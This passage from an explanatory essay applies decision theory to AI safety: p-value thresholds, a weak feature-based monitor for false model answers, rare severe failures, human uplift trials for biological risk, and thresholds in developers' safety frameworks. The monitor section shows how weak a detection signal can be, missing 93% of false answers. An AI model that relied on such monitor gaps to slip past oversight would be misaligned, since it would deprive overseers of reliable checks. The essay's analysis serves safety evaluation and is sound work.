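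The rule contains no p-value, but it does imply how small a p-value the developer should require in a particular study. Suppose the only possibilities are no rise and a rise of δ, and both are equally likely beforehand. A false alarm is a delay when there was no rise. A miss is a release when there was one, and it costs the extra harm minus the cost of the delay that would have prevented it. The developer should delay if

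z > k/2 + ln(K)/k

where z is the observed rise in standard errors, k is δ in standard errors and K is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. The table converts this limit into a one-sided p-value for two studies, the second with four times as much data as the first.

| Costs | Delay if p is below (δ = 2 standard errors) | Delay if p is below (δ = 4 standard errors) |
|---|---|---|
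| A miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Both cost the same | 0.16 | 0.023 |
| A false alarm costs 20 times as much as a miss | 0.006 | 0.003 |

With the first pair of costs and the smaller study, the developer should delay even if the new model did slightly better than the old one in the test, because the smaller study provides too little evidence to outweigh the cost of a miss.

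A threshold of 0.05 is the best choice in the smaller study only if a false alarm is about 3.6 times as bad as a miss, and in the larger study only if a miss is about four times as bad as a false alarm. A developer that always uses 0.05 therefore implicitly changes how it weighs the two errors whenever it collects more data.

### A significant signal that is nearly useless

If 1% of the answers are false, the correlation of 0.02 between the feature and false answers in the opening example corresponds to d = 0.2 and an AUROC of 0.56. Suppose a team builds a monitor that flags an answer when the feature's activation exceeds a cut-off, set so that 5% of true answers are wrongly flagged. If the feature's values for true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width, the cut-off is 1.645 standard deviations above the average for true answers and 1.445 above the average for false ones. The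 monitor then flags about 7.4% of false answers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 74 | 926 | 1,000 |
| True answers | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |

Only 74 of the 5,024 flags are right, or 1.5%. Flags placed at random would be right 1% of the time.

Suppose it costs $1 to check an answer. Checking a flagged answer is worthwhile if catching a false answer saves more than $68, and checking an unflagged one is worthwhile if the saving is more than $103. The flag therefore affects the decision only when the saving is between those two values. Below $68 the team should check nothing, and above $103 it should check everything. Another million examples would make the p-value smaller but would hardly change either threshold.

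The signal has some use when a team can check only about 5,000 answers. Checking the flagged answers would catch 74 false ones, compared with about 50 from checking at random, and reading one more feature takes almost no extra compute. But the monitor is not reliable enough to keep false answers from users, because it misses 93% of them.

### A tiny effect that matters

Suppose the rate of a severe failure rises from 1 in a million uses to 2 in a million, and people will use the model a billion times. The expected number of failures rises from 1,000 to 2,000. In a dataset with equally many uses of the old and new models, the correlation between model and failure would be only 0.0004, one-fiftieth of the correlation in the opening case.

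If each failure causes $1 million of damage, the extra failures cost $1 billion, and a delay that costs $100 million is worthwhile if the probability of the rise is above 10%. At $1,000 of damage per failure, the extra failures cost only $1 million, so the same delay would cost more than it saved even if the rise were certain.

The developer would need about 24 million independent trials of each model for an 80% chance of detecting this rise. If it tested each model 100,000 times, there would be a 74% chance of seeing no failures from either. It can't wait for a significant result before deciding, so it has to rely on other evidence, such as whether milder and more common failures have increased.

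A gradual release can also help. Over the first 10 million uses, the old rate would produce about 10 failures and the new rate about 20. That difference is usually large enough to detect, so the developer could catch the change after about 10 extra failures instead of 1,000. But this works only if the developer notices the failures and can still withdraw the model.

Multiplying by a billion also magnifies any bias in the AI judge. If the judge wrongly reported a failure in one of every million answers from the new model only, the new model would appear to have a thousand extra failures.

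### Whether small effects add up

Psychologists have argued for decades about when a small effect matters. Robert Rosenthal used the aspirin result described earlier, a correlation of about 0.03, to show that squaring a correlation can make a useful treatment look worthless. In that trial, aspirin prevented about one heart attack for every 128 people who took it.

Robert Abelson used baseball in 1985 to make a different argument, that small effects can accumulate. Differences in batting skill accounted for only about 0.3% of the variance in whether a player got a hit in a single turn at bat. But skill stays much the same from one turn to the next, while luck averages out, so over 500 turns the same differences would account for about 61% of the variance in batting averages. Similarly, David Funder and Daniel Ozer wrote in 2019 that a correlation of 0.05 is very small for a single event but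 potentially consequential in the long run. The argument by Götz and colleagues, described earlier, also depends partly on accumulation.

In *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) reply that anyone who claims an effect accumulates needs evidence, or at least an argument that could be proved wrong. Götz and colleagues had relied on research into the Implicit Association Test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious bias. Primbs and colleagues say researchers have not been able to show that the test's small effects accumulate and have no theory of how they would. Some processes work against accumulation. For instance, people can get used to something and stop reacting to it.

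The critics also doubt that the aspirin result shows small effects matter in general, and they use a comparison from Christopher Ferguson. A bulletproof vest has a large effect on whether someone survives being shot, but a tiny effect on deaths in a population where hardly anyone is shot. Similarly, most people in the aspirin trial would never have had a heart attack. Psychologists rarely study groups where most people have nothing to gain from a treatment, so they can't usually explain a small effect this way.

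A safeguard can be effective and still show a tiny correlation with harmful answers if dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a safeguard cuts the share of dangerous requests that get a harmful answer from 40% to 20%, and one request in 10,000 is dangerous. The correlation between the safeguard and harmful answers is 0.22 among dangerous requests but 0.002 across all requests, because nearly all of them are ordinary. If a team finds a correlation of 0.002 in a test made up entirely of dangerous requests, the rarity of such requests can't explain it.

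In interpretability, it is often easy to test whether small signals add up. If a team had 100 latents that each separated false answers from true ones with d = 0.2, and they were independent within each group of answers, their average would have d = 2.0 and an AUROC of 0.92, which would make a useful monitor. But if every pair of latents had a correlation of just 0.1, the average would have d = 0.61 and an AUROC of 0.67, and adding more latents like these could not raise d above 0.63. The team can check how well the latents work together by testing the combination on new responses.

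Both sides of the dispute would accept that aspirin is worthwhile. Primbs and colleagues say it probably is, because it saves many lives and costs very little, and they want researchers to judge other effects against their costs in the same way. *To P or not to P?* (Munafò, 2024) recommends reporting effects in practical units, which makes this easier. Munafò's research group produced figures that a city official could use directly. It had pubs and bars in Bristol alternate between serving and not serving alcohol-free beer on draught. They sold 29 litres less alcoholic beer a week when the alcohol-free beer was available (interval 5 to 53 litres), a fall of about 5%, and their takings did not change.

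### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reports a randomised trial of whether GPT-4 helped people find information relevant to creating biological threats. Studies like this are called human uplift trials because they measure how much better people do with a model than without it. The participants were 50 biology experts and 50 students. In each group, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

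Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which came from people with access to GPT-4. Access raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and raised completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. None of the differences was significant after a Bonferroni correction. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift", but noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only that.

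The trial could reliably detect only large effects. With 25 people in each condition, a single one-sided test at the 0.05 level has 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. If the correction covered all 50 combinations of five measures, five tasks and two groups, the same power would require a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, argued that the correction had hidden a warning. He reasoned that the study had one obvious hypothesis, that access to the model makes people more accurate, and that a single hypothesis needs no correction. He also pointed out that a non-significant result from such small groups does not rule out an effect, and wrote that even a tiny effect in this area could be catastrophic.

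Marcus is right that a correction that protects against false alarms was a poor fit for a trial meant to give early warning. But his case for a single test would be stronger if OpenAI had named total accuracy as the main outcome beforehand. Accuracy was one of five measures, and picking it afterwards would be a forking path, as described earlier.

Some of his other evidence is weaker than it looks. Experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which he compared to five coin tosses all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. He also noted that four of 25 experts with the model reached a high score on one task, compared with one of 25 without it. A one-sided Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.17, even before correcting for the choice of one task out of five.

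OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, but it had already accepted part of the objection in its original report. It warned there that missing a real risk could be far more harmful than a false alarm, and that standard tests are designed mainly to prevent false alarms. It also said that nobody yet knew how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous. Without that threshold, OpenAI could not have used any result to decide whether to act.

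Some readers took the result as evidence of safety anyway. One forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, although its text acknowledged that the study was too small to detect small effects. Its author later added a note about Marcus's criticism. Walsh (2024) thought even "at most a mild uplift" might overstate what the trial had shown. He had the same concern about a study by the research organisation RAND, which found no increase in risk but tested only people's ability to write a plan.

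### The trials of 2025 and 2026

Trials were still rare and small the following year. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven AI developers and lists only one trial, which Anthropic ran with groups of 8 to 10 people. With groups that small, a trial has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 1.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best language models of the time. The participants spent eight weeks on practical laboratory tasks. The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks.

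| Analysis | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| One core task, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| The same task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |
| Core tasks, estimated by pooling data from all tasks | | | 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35) |
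| A new task of the same kind, estimated from the pooled data | | | 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The main result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but far fewer people succeeded. They calculate that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

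The remaining rows suggest a benefit, and the last ratio has an 85.5% probability of being above 1. But the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. The comparison of regular attenders leaves out 25 people who missed too many sessions, so it loses some of the protection of random assignment. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. These results are not independent, because they come from the same people, who had to finish the early steps to reach the later ones.

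The trial is more informative about the absolute difference than about the ratio. The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with models, and a 95% interval for the difference, based on Wilson's method, runs from a fall of 9.9 points to a rise of 6.9. This excludes the rise of more than 20 points that the researchers had planned for. Because success was rare, the interval still allows for a doubling of the success rate. If 6.6% of people succeed without help, a doubling adds only 6.6 points.

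Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect for work done on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study was not fully randomised. Ten participants alternated between having and not having the models, while another 47 mostly did one task each under one condition.

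The two studies are compatible because answering difficult questions at a desk is different from completing practical work. The effect on computer-based tasks is far more certain statistically, but how much it should influence a decision about real-world risk depends on how often people who can answer such questions can also do the practical work, which that study did not measure.

A reanalysis in November 2026 changed the interpretation of the laboratory trial but not its main result. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined a task in which 12 people with models had succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 people as getting a preparatory step right, which suggested that most of them then failed at the practical work. The reanalysis counted 29, so the success rate among people who had prepared correctly was up to 41% (12 of 29) instead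 of 21%, although with so few people the interval runs from 26% to 59%.

Some of the failures happened because the models gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. So no matter how precisely the trial measured the older models, it is weak evidence about current ones.

#### From trial results to estimates of risk

To use a trial in the decision rule, someone has to estimate how much a difference in success rates changes the probability of harm. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to make this estimate for the laboratory trial. Thirty were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology. Their median prediction was that 12% of trial participants would succeed without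 models and 27% with them.

They also estimated the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, they gave a median estimate of 0.7%.

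If such an outbreak cost $1 trillion, an increase in its probability from 0.3% to 0.7% would add $4 billion to the expected loss. A $2 billion safeguard that prevented the whole increase would then be worth buying. The actual result lowered the estimate, so it gives no reason to buy that safeguard. By this reasoning, the trial was relevant to the decision even though its main result was not statistically significant, because a different result could have changed the best action.

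These estimates are forecasters' opinions, and the middle half of the first set ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Two people at opposite ends of that range could agree completely about the trial and still make opposite decisions.

### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI developers publish safety frameworks that list which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. For example, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 protections as meant for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use weapons capable of mass harm. "Significantly" here means substantially, not that p is below 0.05. The definition includes no minimum increase in success and no acceptable error rate for the tests.

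A later threshold is more specific but still has no numbers. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes a 2026 revision to Anthropic's policy, which changed the wording from help for moderately resourced teams with expert support to a model that could take the place of a world-leading specialist in developing novel weapons. Researchers could test this by comparing teams that have the model with teams that have a specialist, but they would first have to decide how much worse the model could do and still count as a substitute.

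Anthropic also compares new models with its existing ones, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond the company's most capable model. This kind of comparison needs a margin too. If a developer's tests cannot detect an increase of 1 percentage point, and each new model becomes the baseline for the next, ten releases could add 10 points without any comparison showing a change.

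The burden of proof matters as much as the threshold. Anthropic applied the Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. Under this approach, an inconclusive test leads to more safeguards, which would not happen if the developer waited for a significant increase.

The laboratory trial shows why stating numbers would help. Suppose a framework required safeguards unless a trial could show that the model raised novices' success rate by less than a stated amount. This trial can rule out increases above about 5.4 percentage points if the tolerated error is 5%, but only those above about 8.8 points if it is 1%.

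| Largest acceptable rise | Tolerated error of 5% | Tolerated error of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| 7 points | Not required | Safeguards required |
| 10 points | Not required | Not required |

A developer that chose its decision thresholds after the trial could also choose the outcome, because the same data can lead to different decisions under different thresholds. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, recommends in a post for METR (2026) that companies think beforehand about which results should trigger safeguards, and that researchers register their predictions. He gives the example of a future 15-point rise, which would be easier to interpret now that a baseline exists.

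A developer that leaves out a fixed number still has to draw the line somewhere when it decides whether to release a model. If it does set a number, it should revise it over time. OpenAI noted in its 2024 report that the dangerous level of access to information probably changes as other technology becomes easier to get. The number should also be stricter, because a trial may underestimate what people could do with more practice or better tools, so a model could pass and still be dangerous.

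Timing is a harder problem, because four new frontier models came out during the trial, and Righetti writes that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. He suggests running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. If a company keeps control of its model, it can tighten the safeguards when a later trial finds a problem, so a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Missing a danger is much more harmful when people can download the model, because the company can't take it back. By the rule at the start of this section, weaker evidence of danger should then be enough to delay the release.
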